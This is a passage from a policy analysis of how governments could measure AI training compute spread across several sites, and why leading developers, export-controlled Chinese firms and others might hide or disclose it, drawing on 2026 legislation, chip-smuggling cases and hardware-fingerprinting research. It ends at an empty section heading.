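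The record would also be the most useful part for adding up scattered compute, since a location check on one chip does not show how many others its owner has. Even a compulsory record would cover only exports, so the act would not apply to a developer that spread a run over several sites inside the United States. It would do more to reveal foreign developers, including any that obtained smuggled chips.

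### Counting operations on the chip

A meter on each chip would count the operations it performs rather than its capacity to perform them. Ansari describes designs that differ mainly in where they put the protection. One spreads thousands of security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip computes. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area, but anyone with physical access to the chip could attack them. Another design puts a second processor in a sealed enclosure and monitors all data entering and leaving the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but nobody has yet worked out how much it would slow the chip down.

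The design with a sealed processor is supposed to count work only once when several chips repeat it. A proposal by Yonadav Shavit, which Ansari also covers, could help officials identify the chips that worked on the same model. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights and compute a short code from it, and inspectors would compare these codes with the developer's training records. In low-communication training, all the sites start each round from the same weights, so copies saved then would in principle produce the same code at every site.

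None of this is ready for use. Ansari rates both meters and proofs of training as needing research and development, and reports another assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. The survey argues that the meters don't have to be impossible to defeat. If the possible cheater is a company, it would be enough for cheating to cost more than complying. If it is a government, it would be enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector could find later. The survey compares this with nuclear safeguards, which also aim to reveal violations instead of making them physically impossible.

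*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and colleagues, suggests an alternative that could work with existing chips. Inspectors would use sensors in the data centre to measure quantities such as power use, estimate from these how much computing had taken place, and check whether the developer's declared work added up to that total. If the site had done much more computing than the developer declared, the difference could be part of an undeclared run.

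This check works only at sites that inspectors know about. The report treats hidden data centres and large decentralised collections of chips as a separate problem, which meters and sensors at declared sites do little to solve. It also limits its proposals to activities using thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 2,900 H100s is close to the lower end of that range, and with newer chips the same run will need even fewer.

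### Employees and inspectors

A person who knows about the whole run can report its total compute without any new equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among its six layers of verification, and notes that all three could also uncover hidden sites. It describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. But they depend on how many people know about the run and how loyal those people are, so a small team that believes in its project may keep a secret that a large company could not.

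American law gives such people limited protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. Someone who reported that a developer had hidden compute from the European Commission would be describing a breach of the AI Act. But the United States has had no general duty to report training compute since President Trump revoked the Biden order, so an employee who revealed a large secret run there might be describing something lawful.

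Federal whistleblower protections designed for AI workers were still proposals in August 2026. California has had some since SB 53 took effect in January, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened the safeguards.

Protection from dismissal may also not be enough to persuade someone with a valuable stake in the company to report it. Daniel Kokotajlo risked almost $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI dropped the demand after press coverage. In American banking, an informant can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties for money laundering if these exceed $1 million. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million even for a provider with little turnover, so a reward at the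 same percentages could reach €1.5 million to €4.5 million. That would be a strong incentive for staff at an obscure developer, though it might attract false accusations from people who misunderstood how the law counts compute.

Inspectors can check such accusations, and Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today. Inspection takes a lot of staff, but if officials have a complete list of data centres, scattering a run can make it more likely to be inspected, even if they can visit only some of the sites. Suppose they visit a random tenth of the sites each year. A run in one building has a 10 per cent chance of a visit, while a run spread over ten buildings has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one. Officials would see only part of the run there, but they could use the site's logs and connections to find the rest.

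That advantage depends on the list being complete and the visits unexpected. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for referring to "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand.

Most of these measures count something that a developer cannot easily reduce by spreading out its compute, but none is enough by itself to determine a model's total.

| Measure | What it counts | Ansari's rating | What is missing from the total |
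|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | chip-hours per customer | usable now | other providers and owned chips |
| KYC rule | customers and their owners | near term | how much each used elsewhere |
| Chip registry | chips per owner | near term | how the owner used them |
| Location checks | whereabouts of each chip | near term (software) | who else is working on the model |
| On-chip meters | operations per chip | needs research | links between chips |
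| Inspections | chips and logs at one site | usable now | sites nobody has listed |

A registry combined with pooled cloud records would cover both owned and rented chips, and could reveal most organisations with enough compute to cross a threshold. Officials could then ask those organisations what they had trained. Neither measure requires a new kind of chip, so the main obstacle for the next few years is that no authority has access to both.

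### Counting a company's spending

Another approach doesn't require a compute total. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in June 2025, proposes imposing duties on companies based on characteristics such as their spending on AI research and development. A company that spent more than a set amount would have to manage the risks of all its work, however it divided its compute among models or sites.

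A spending threshold has clear advantages over a compute threshold. A company would gain nothing by moving part of a run to another data centre, since its accounts include the bills from both. Disputes over whether to count synthetic data or failed runs would matter less, because the company pays for those as well. More efficient training, which brought some of Anthropic's 2026 models below California's threshold, would not exempt a developer unless it also spent less. Anthropic's computing bill alone would put it above any plausible limit.

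Rules of this kind reach market leaders most reliably, and governments already know who those are. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that chip time would cost about $21 million, or $210 million for 10^26 FLOP. A spending limit high enough to exempt ordinary technology companies could therefore miss a developer that had crossed a compute threshold. It would also miss a network of volunteers with no shared financial accounts. A private company that didn't publish its accounts might escape notice until somebody investigated it.

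Lawmakers have tried combining compute thresholds with financial ones. According to Hyperdimensional, later versions of SB 1047 applied to models above 10^26 operations only if training also cost more than $100 million, which would have raised the effective threshold as computing became cheaper. SB 53 uses the company's revenue instead of training cost. Both still require a compute figure. A law could instead apply to developers that exceed either a spending threshold or a compute threshold. The spending threshold would cover the large companies, so the law would rely on pooled records or a registry only for developers too small to meet it.

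### Privacy, cost and going underground

To add up scattered compute, some authority must learn a good deal about who uses computers and how much. If a list of large jobs leaks, it can reveal a company's plans to competitors, even without code or data. Ansari also relays warnings that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse chip registries, and that established companies could use control over compute to keep out rivals. European privacy law makes it harder to exchange records with the United States. More secure methods can prove a fact about a job without revealing its contents, but the survey concludes that full privacy and full verification are incompatible.

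Supporters reply that the rules need only concern very large users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends this limit and a requirement that several parties approve any enforcement action. This answer works well for a threshold at the frontier, but less well for a system that flags anyone with a few hundred chips, as the rate test of Seferis and Fist could at 10^25 FLOP. A similar problem arose in banking, where US tax officials seized the accounts of small businesses that had deposited legally earned cash in small amounts, until Congress restricted the practice in 2019. A pattern of compute use that justifies questioning a customer would not justify cutting off the customer's access before the question is answered.

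Governments outside the United States have another reason to object, since some proposals would let an authority switch off chips remotely. Ansari considers this politically speculative because it would give countries that produce chips power over those that import them. But a registry or meter could report total compute without a remote switch and leave enforcement to the courts of the country where the chips are.

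The cost to governments looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require about ten more officials and $12 million between 2026 and 2031. This is a poor guide to the cost to industry, because the office does not count new conditions on export licences as a burden on companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposes the bill, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. The only evidence for this is Foster's account, since the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia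 did not comment. His account concerns the location of chips, which is much easier to check than what they compute.

Ball's deeper objection is that attempts to govern AI may leave governments with less control than before. He compares these attempts with the "War on Drugs" and fears that they would push development out of sight. He would prefer governments to build the institutions and skills to cope with AI wherever it appears. Milton Mueller doubts that such control is possible at all, because governments would have to control all distributed computing.

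The comparison with drugs is partly apt. Ansari cites a mathematical model of export controls in which very strict rules speed up the rival country's chip development, while very loose ones allow persistent evasion. Careful enforcement at a cost companies can bear works best in the model. Domestic rules could plausibly have a similar effect, since a developer might tolerate a registration form but move abroad to avoid a licence.

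Advanced AI chips, though, are much harder to make than illegal drugs, which can be produced in a small hidden laboratory. The chips come from a few factories and pass through a few large sellers, so a government can follow many of them without watching every computer. That answers Mueller's argument for now, but the answer will weaken as algorithms improve and if more countries learn to make such chips. A registry started now would also have to deal with the millions of chips that companies have already bought.

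## Reasons leading developers have to hide compute or to show it

In 2024 Dean Ball thought OpenAI and the other market leaders were unlikely to hide their training compute from the government, though he gave little explanation. He did remark in Hyperdimensional that the Biden administration's threshold was basically a way to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to officials about their plans, and that it was adequate for that purpose. These companies keep a great deal secret, but much of that secrecy is aimed at competitors, and a company may not mind a regulator knowing a number that it wants to hide from its rivals.

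### Secrets kept from rivals, the public and the state

Anyone can test a released model, so a rival that also knew its training compute could work out how efficient the developer's methods were. Pretraining loss reveals similar information. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes charts of this loss as one of the leading companies' most sensitive secrets, because they reflect the quality of a company's data, model designs and algorithms. Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's chart on 22 November 2026. Kaplan replied twelve days later with Anthropic's, which included three unreleased models from August, September and November.

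The American government already sees information that these companies do not show the public. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, describes the arrangements in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026), a June article for Lawfare. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements that let a Commerce Department office test their models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. The office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has completed more than 40 assessments. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing results while it continued testing, so the public learned less about the models even though the companies still gave the government access.

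A company that lets officials test an unreleased model has already shown them something at least as sensitive as its compute total, though the tests do not reveal that total.

A company has reason to hide its compute from the state if it fears that officials or their contractors will leak trade secrets. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes letting independent evaluators read a developer's unredacted risk reports but barring them from disclosing a model's architecture, cost or size. A regulator could receive compute totals on the same terms. The framework doesn't require developers to report those totals, even though it uses training compute to decide which developers the rules cover.

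### Why leaders train at several sites

Google and OpenAI spread training over several data centres for Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5, probably because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place, so this is poor evidence that they wanted to hide anything. In his Hyperdimensional article, Ball says a developer that needs ten gigawatts may find it easier to get two gigawatts in each of five places. He adds that large companies already have data centres across the country and would love to pool them for a single run.

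At about $38 billion per gigawatt, each of those five sites would cost about $76 billion, and nobody trying to avoid attention would build five sites that expensive. Google and OpenAI are also publicly known to have used several data centres for these models.

### What a leader would lose by hiding

A leading developer depends on investors to pay for its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion, and investors who provide such sums want to know what they are paying for. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing at the beginning of June 2026, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). A listed company has to publish audited accounts, and its investors can sue if it misleads them about how it spends billions of dollars. The accounts would not state the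 training compute of any one model, but they would make it dangerous for the company to give a regulator a description of its computing that did not match what it had told investors.

Employees are another risk for a company that wants to hide a large run, because many of them have to work on it. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous reporting channels, forbid retaliation against people who report to the government in good faith, and ban contracts that restrict such reports. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft federal law, released by members of both parties in Congress in June 2026, that also includes whistleblower protections, compulsory third-party audits and civil penalties. A company that planned to falsify its compute figures would have little reason to ask for stronger protection for the people most likely to expose it.

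The government is also an important customer. Tillipman points out that the main frontier developers all sell to federal agencies and want to sell more. Earlier in 2026, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the government escalated until officials designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but the other developers had seen what could happen to a company that defied the government. When President Trump created a voluntary system for reviewing new models in June, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it within days. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the discussions explained that companies wanted to be in the government's "good graces".

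This kind of pressure makes it risky for a company to defy the government openly, but it does not guarantee that the company will be candid. A company that believes officials may punish it for political reasons has a reason to cooperate visibly while volunteering as little as possible.

California's fines are tiny compared with the loss of federal business. SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer, which by definition earns more than $500 million a year, so the maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Anthropic's computing bill is almost $10 billion a quarter, and at that rate $1 million pays for about 13 minutes of computing. The European Union can fine a provider 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. If SB 53's fine were the only consequence, a large developer could treat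 it as a minor business expense. The deterrent for a leading developer is everything else that would follow if the deception came out, including lawsuits from investors and the distrust of officials whose cooperation it needs for its next release.

A leader would face these consequences only if someone discovered the deception. Discovery is likely if the company conceals an entire run, because engineers, accountants and suppliers would all hold part of the evidence. It is less likely if the company leaves the compute used for some synthetic data or a teacher model out of its total, since staff might regard the omission as a legitimate reading of the rules. A leader that wanted to stay below a threshold would therefore be safer using a narrow definition of training compute than spreading its chips across different sites.

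### When a government can stop a release

A leading developer has more to fear from officials who can keep its product off the market. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary review, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Fable and Mythos models. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the sequence in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled the models for every customer.

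The department relaxed the controls on 26 June to let selected partners use Mythos 5. It ended them on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). For more than two weeks, most customers had been unable to use Anthropic's two best models.

Mayer Brown calls the action unprecedented. The department had applied export controls to a model's weights or source code, but had never treated the model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software remotely was not an export if they received no technology or source code. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its legal powers.

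Training compute played no known part in the decision. According to public reports, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit those flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* identifies Amazon as the apparent source of the report and criticises the government for acting without formal testing or an agreed threshold. Anthropic could not have prevented the order by hiding its compute total, because officials were reacting to what people had done with a released model.

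OpenAI had a similar experience without receiving a formal order. Before launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it showed the government what the model could do, and at the government's request it first released the model only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites a report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Adam Conner argues there that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will find it hard to refuse a request.

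Mayer Brown interprets the letter to Anthropic more narrowly, as a response to the hacking abilities of particular models, and says the department might adopt more precise controls later. The controls ended quickly, which fits this interpretation, but OpenAI's wait for approval fits Conner's better. By October the administration had not published its framework, and Conner (2026), writing in Lawfare, listed which models it covers as an open question.

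This uncertainty affects what a developer would want to hide. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of models' abilities to decide which ones are covered, so a developer cannot stay below the secret threshold by adjusting its number of operations. It has more reason to play down test results, or to keep a powerful model for its own use and never submit it for release. Anthropic warned, in a statement carried by The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, that the government would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers if it applied the same standard to everyone.

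If companies kept their best models in-house, officials might start to use compute as a clue to what those companies had built, which would give the companies a reason to hide their compute. The same incentive could arise if the Commerce Department published technical criteria for the models it wants to control, which Mayer Brown suggests it could do. A criterion based on compute would give developers a specific number to avoid. So far there is no sign that Anthropic has reacted to the June episode by hiding its models. Five months later, it published loss figures for three models it had not released.

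### Anthropic's case for a lower threshold

In its June framework, Anthropic proposed federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP. The rules would apply only to those that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says the rules would likely cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

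When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described California's threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Most of its 2026 models fell below it. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. He acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see competitors' training data.

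On a favourable reading, this is good evidence that Anthropic does not want to hide from the state. A company trying to escape oversight would have defended the threshold that most of its models fell below. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for penalties based on worldwide revenue and for legal authority to block dangerous releases, both of which could hurt the company's own business. Anthropic had published these proposals by 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department acted against it, and it still supported the lower threshold in December.

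David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, sees the proposal as a burden on Anthropic's smaller competitors. He argued in November that richer companies could more easily absorb the costs of a 10^25 threshold, according to EconoTimes. In October he attacked a bill circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written. He predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

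Sacks objects to approval before release as well as to the threshold. In August he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answered that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which courts make companies pay for harm their products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A court deciding a liability case would not need to know whether the model had crossed a compute threshold, so a developer would have less reason to conceal its total.

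The financial test in Anthropic's framework answers much of the complaint about small firms. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting it. Sacks's argument is stronger in the long run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The forecast counts models, and one company may train many, but a compute threshold will exclude fewer and fewer developers. A company with $500 million in revenue can already afford a run of that size, which costs roughly $21 million. The financial test would then decide who is covered, and many successful technology companies might eventually meet it.

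Europe already applies a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which gives Sacks's argument some further support. The market leaders have had to prepare for the European rules, so an American rule at the same level would require less extra work from them than from a company that sells only in the United States.

The two readings disagree about Anthropic's motives, but both imply that the company is willing to show the government its compute. A company that hopes regulation will burden its rivals more than itself still has to comply, and it would lose the advantage if officials caught it cheating. OpenAI also has something to gain from regulation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 framework would write the main provisions of state laws such as SB 53 into federal law and stop the states from making their own rules.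 OpenAI would accept federal oversight in return for facing one set of requirements instead of several.

Support for a rule is weaker evidence than accurate reporting under it, and these proposals come from only two companies. Anthropic's proposal would also exclude the obscure developer that worried Ball, because such a company would probably not meet the financial test, no matter how much compute it used.

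### If leading companies agreed to slow down

These incentives would change if the leading companies agreed to slow down. A threshold like California's adds paperwork and some risk of delay, but it lets a developer use as much compute as it can afford. A slowdown would restrict how much a company could do to improve its models. Any company that secretly exceeded the limit would gain on competitors that respected it, and each would have reason to suspect the others. This problem became more than theoretical in November, when Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits. Kaplan wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures.

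*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) discusses how outsiders could verify such a slowdown. Its plan would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. The company could keep its chips running by using them to serve customers instead. In one illustration, capabilities research takes 66 per cent of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one, while the share used to serve customers rises to 51 per cent.

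The company would first record every job its chips run, along with the type of chip, the hours used, the person responsible and, for many jobs, the model involved. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The first group includes training, generating data and experiments with new algorithms. Every two weeks, for example, the company would publish each group's share of compute, an estimate of the error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check the results.

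Dean and Larsen conclude that these disclosures would be too unreliable to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to understate their capabilities work. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent despite these incentives. That figure is an estimate, and nobody has yet tried the system on a company determined to cheat.

Dean and Larsen also want false reports to have serious consequences. Companies could begin by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, but the pair would move them as soon as possible into financial disclosures or a law with stronger penalties, because California's maximum fine is only $1 million. They expect greater liability would also lead chief executives and boards to check the figures themselves, since a director who signs a report would want to be sure that no one in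 the company had falsified it.

Records this detailed would also help a government that only wanted to enforce a compute threshold. An auditor could find all the jobs that contributed to one model and add up their operations, wherever the chips were. But a small error in the company-wide shares could still conceal a large run. If the 6 per cent refers to a company's entire compute, Anthropic's 6 per cent would be worth almost $600 million a quarter, enough to pay for nearly three training runs of 10^26 FLOP at about $210 million each.

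## Reasons other actors have to hide compute

Dean Ball never said who his "other actor" might be. His article in Hyperdimensional lists groups that would gain from training across many sites, including startups, universities and open-source developers, because they are short of chips and could pool what they have. He added that Chinese developers have an extra reason to use compute efficiently, because American export controls restrict which chips they can buy. Of these groups, only the Chinese developers clearly have something to hide from a government as well.

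Other actors' motives for hiding compute depend on which government is looking, what they would gain, how much compute they could get, and whether there is an easier way to get the same result.

| Actor | Hiding from | To gain | Compute in reach | Cheaper way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers under export controls | Washington, perhaps Beijing | faster chips | about 10^25 FLOP or more | chips in other countries, distillation |
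| Small companies near a threshold | the EU or California | lower legal costs | about 10^25 FLOP | a slightly smaller run |
| Volunteer and token-funded networks | nobody so far | little, since they need publicity | about 5 × 10^23 FLOP so far | none needed |
| Governments breaking an agreement | other governments | a military or economic lead | most of the country's chips | staying out of the agreement, theft |
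| Criminal and terrorist groups | police and intelligence agencies | a dangerous ability | very little, with rare exceptions | open models |

### Developers under export controls

The United States requires a licence to sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to Chinese companies. A Chinese developer that has chips sold without one will want to hide them from the US government. But the possible offence is how it got the chips, and it could publish the exact number of operations in a run without revealing which chips performed them.

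The accusations against DeepSeek began in the press. In December 2025 The Information, an American technology publication, cited unnamed sources who said DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips had first gone into data centres in countries that permitted their sale. ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia* reports that Nvidia said such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it pursued every tip.

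Two months later a senior Trump administration official made the same accusation in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official thought DeepSeek probably kept the Nvidia chips together at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond, and the Chinese embassy replied with a general complaint about export controls.

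Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has faced more detailed accusations. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it had acquired servers with Blackwell chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the accusation (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

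In November Bloomberg described financing documents for a deal in which Moonshot rented 32 servers with Blackwell chips in Qingyang, in western China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, reports that the servers belonged to a Beijing company whose website calls it a drone distributor. The owner had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents do not show where that company got them. Moonshot disputed the documents and said it had no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained an export licence.

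The deal would not have taken Moonshot over a compute threshold. If each server held the usual eight chips, there were 256 chips in total, each capable of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, they could perform about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, less than a quarter of the European threshold.

The models these companies have released provide better evidence. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 report by Will DePue, looks for traces of the random numbers that filled each model's weights before training began. A program generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed, and their arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the weights but doesn't completely erase the original pattern, so DePue could search about 6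 trillion combinations of seed and layout for a match.

Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The only other explanation DePue found is specially configured hardware from Nvidia's rival AMD. The report rules this out for one of the DeepSeek models and describes it as very unlikely for the other five.

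A match identifies the kind of chip the developer used to create the starting weights. The developer probably trained the model on the same kind of chip, but a match cannot show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. A company that rented Blackwells in Malaysia would leave the same pattern as one that smuggled them into China. A match is still stronger evidence than an unnamed official's claim, because other people can download the weights and repeat the search. The official who spoke to Reuters had predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from its model. If that model was DeepSeek-V4, released in April, at least one of those signs remained.

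Unemployment Labs also estimates the size of the runs from each model's parameters and training data. Kimi K3 probably needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months, although the number could be anywhere from 1,000 to 8,000. At the midpoint of the main estimate, 2,500 chips running for 75 days at 35 per cent of their top speed would perform about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a developer under export controls can reach the European threshold.

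The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek said it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, so its account of that run looks honest. A Chinese developer has some reason to understate a very large total, because it could prompt questions about where the chips came from, but the accusations so far concern smuggling and distillation, not false totals.

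They do not describe a scattered run either. The American official said DeepSeek's chips were at one site, and according to the documents about Moonshot, all 32 servers were in one city. Kratsios accused Moonshot of getting chips in more than one way but did not say it had combined them in a single run. Low-communication training could become useful to a company that obtained smuggled chips in small batches, since 256 chips are only about a tenth of what Kimi K3 needed.

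### Huang's testimony and the Megaspeed case

Several proposals for tracing scattered compute rely on chip sellers' records, but in December 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the largest seller, admitted that the company could not always follow its chips. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that, to his regret, he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he added that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that "no company alone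 can stop smuggling".

Many of the senators' questions concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed then imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

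The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that on 8 December the government alleged that a Chinese chief executive had worked with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia servers to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

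Nobody has proved the allegations, but the later imports show that a seller achieves little by refusing a customer who can buy from someone else. At $70,000 per Blackwell, the price Unemployment Labs uses, $787 million would pay for about 11,000 chips, several times as many as Kimi K3 probably needed. The census may show how many of them are still in Megaspeed's data centres.

In another case besides Megaspeed, a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China. Even 100,000 chips as fast as an H100 would be more than 30 times the number needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The smuggled chips presumably have many owners, so no single developer could use them all, but US officials would not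 know how many each developer had.

### What Beijing knows, and the cheaper routes

A company that hides chips from the US government may on paper have to hide them from the Chinese government too, though in practice it need not. China has also barred Blackwells for AI work to encourage the use of domestic chips, according to Wccftech's *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (2026). *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Moonshot got around both countries' controls.

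The buyers seem to have done little to hide their purchases from Chinese officials. A Beijing bank lent 200 million yuan (about $30 million) to the owner of the Qingyang servers and accepted the servers as part of the security. The servers are in one of the country's national computing hubs. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes other purchases that left records. Beijing may tolerate these purchases or enforce its ban badly. In either case, a Chinese regulator that wanted to know a model's training compute could ask the developer, which has no obvious reason to lie.

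Smuggled compute is also expensive. Bloomberg estimated that the price in the Qingyang deal was about four and a half times the American rate. Using chips in another country is cheaper. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complaining of reports that Chinese developers did this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. It can also involve far more chips than the smuggling cases did. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report on about 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia for the Chinese company ByteDance, at least twelve times its main estimate for Kimi K3.

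American officials have been trying to close this route. In June 2026, they feared that a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies acquire Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries, and new guidance aimed to close the gap (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51 per cent of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). As renting chips abroad becomes harder, smuggling will look more attractive, even at several times the price.

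A developer can also manage with less compute. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, which would have made K3 more capable for the compute it used. Other Chinese companies have apparently not switched to Blackwells. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Tencent and three other developers all matched Hopper chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on a different kind of AI chip.

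### Small companies near a threshold

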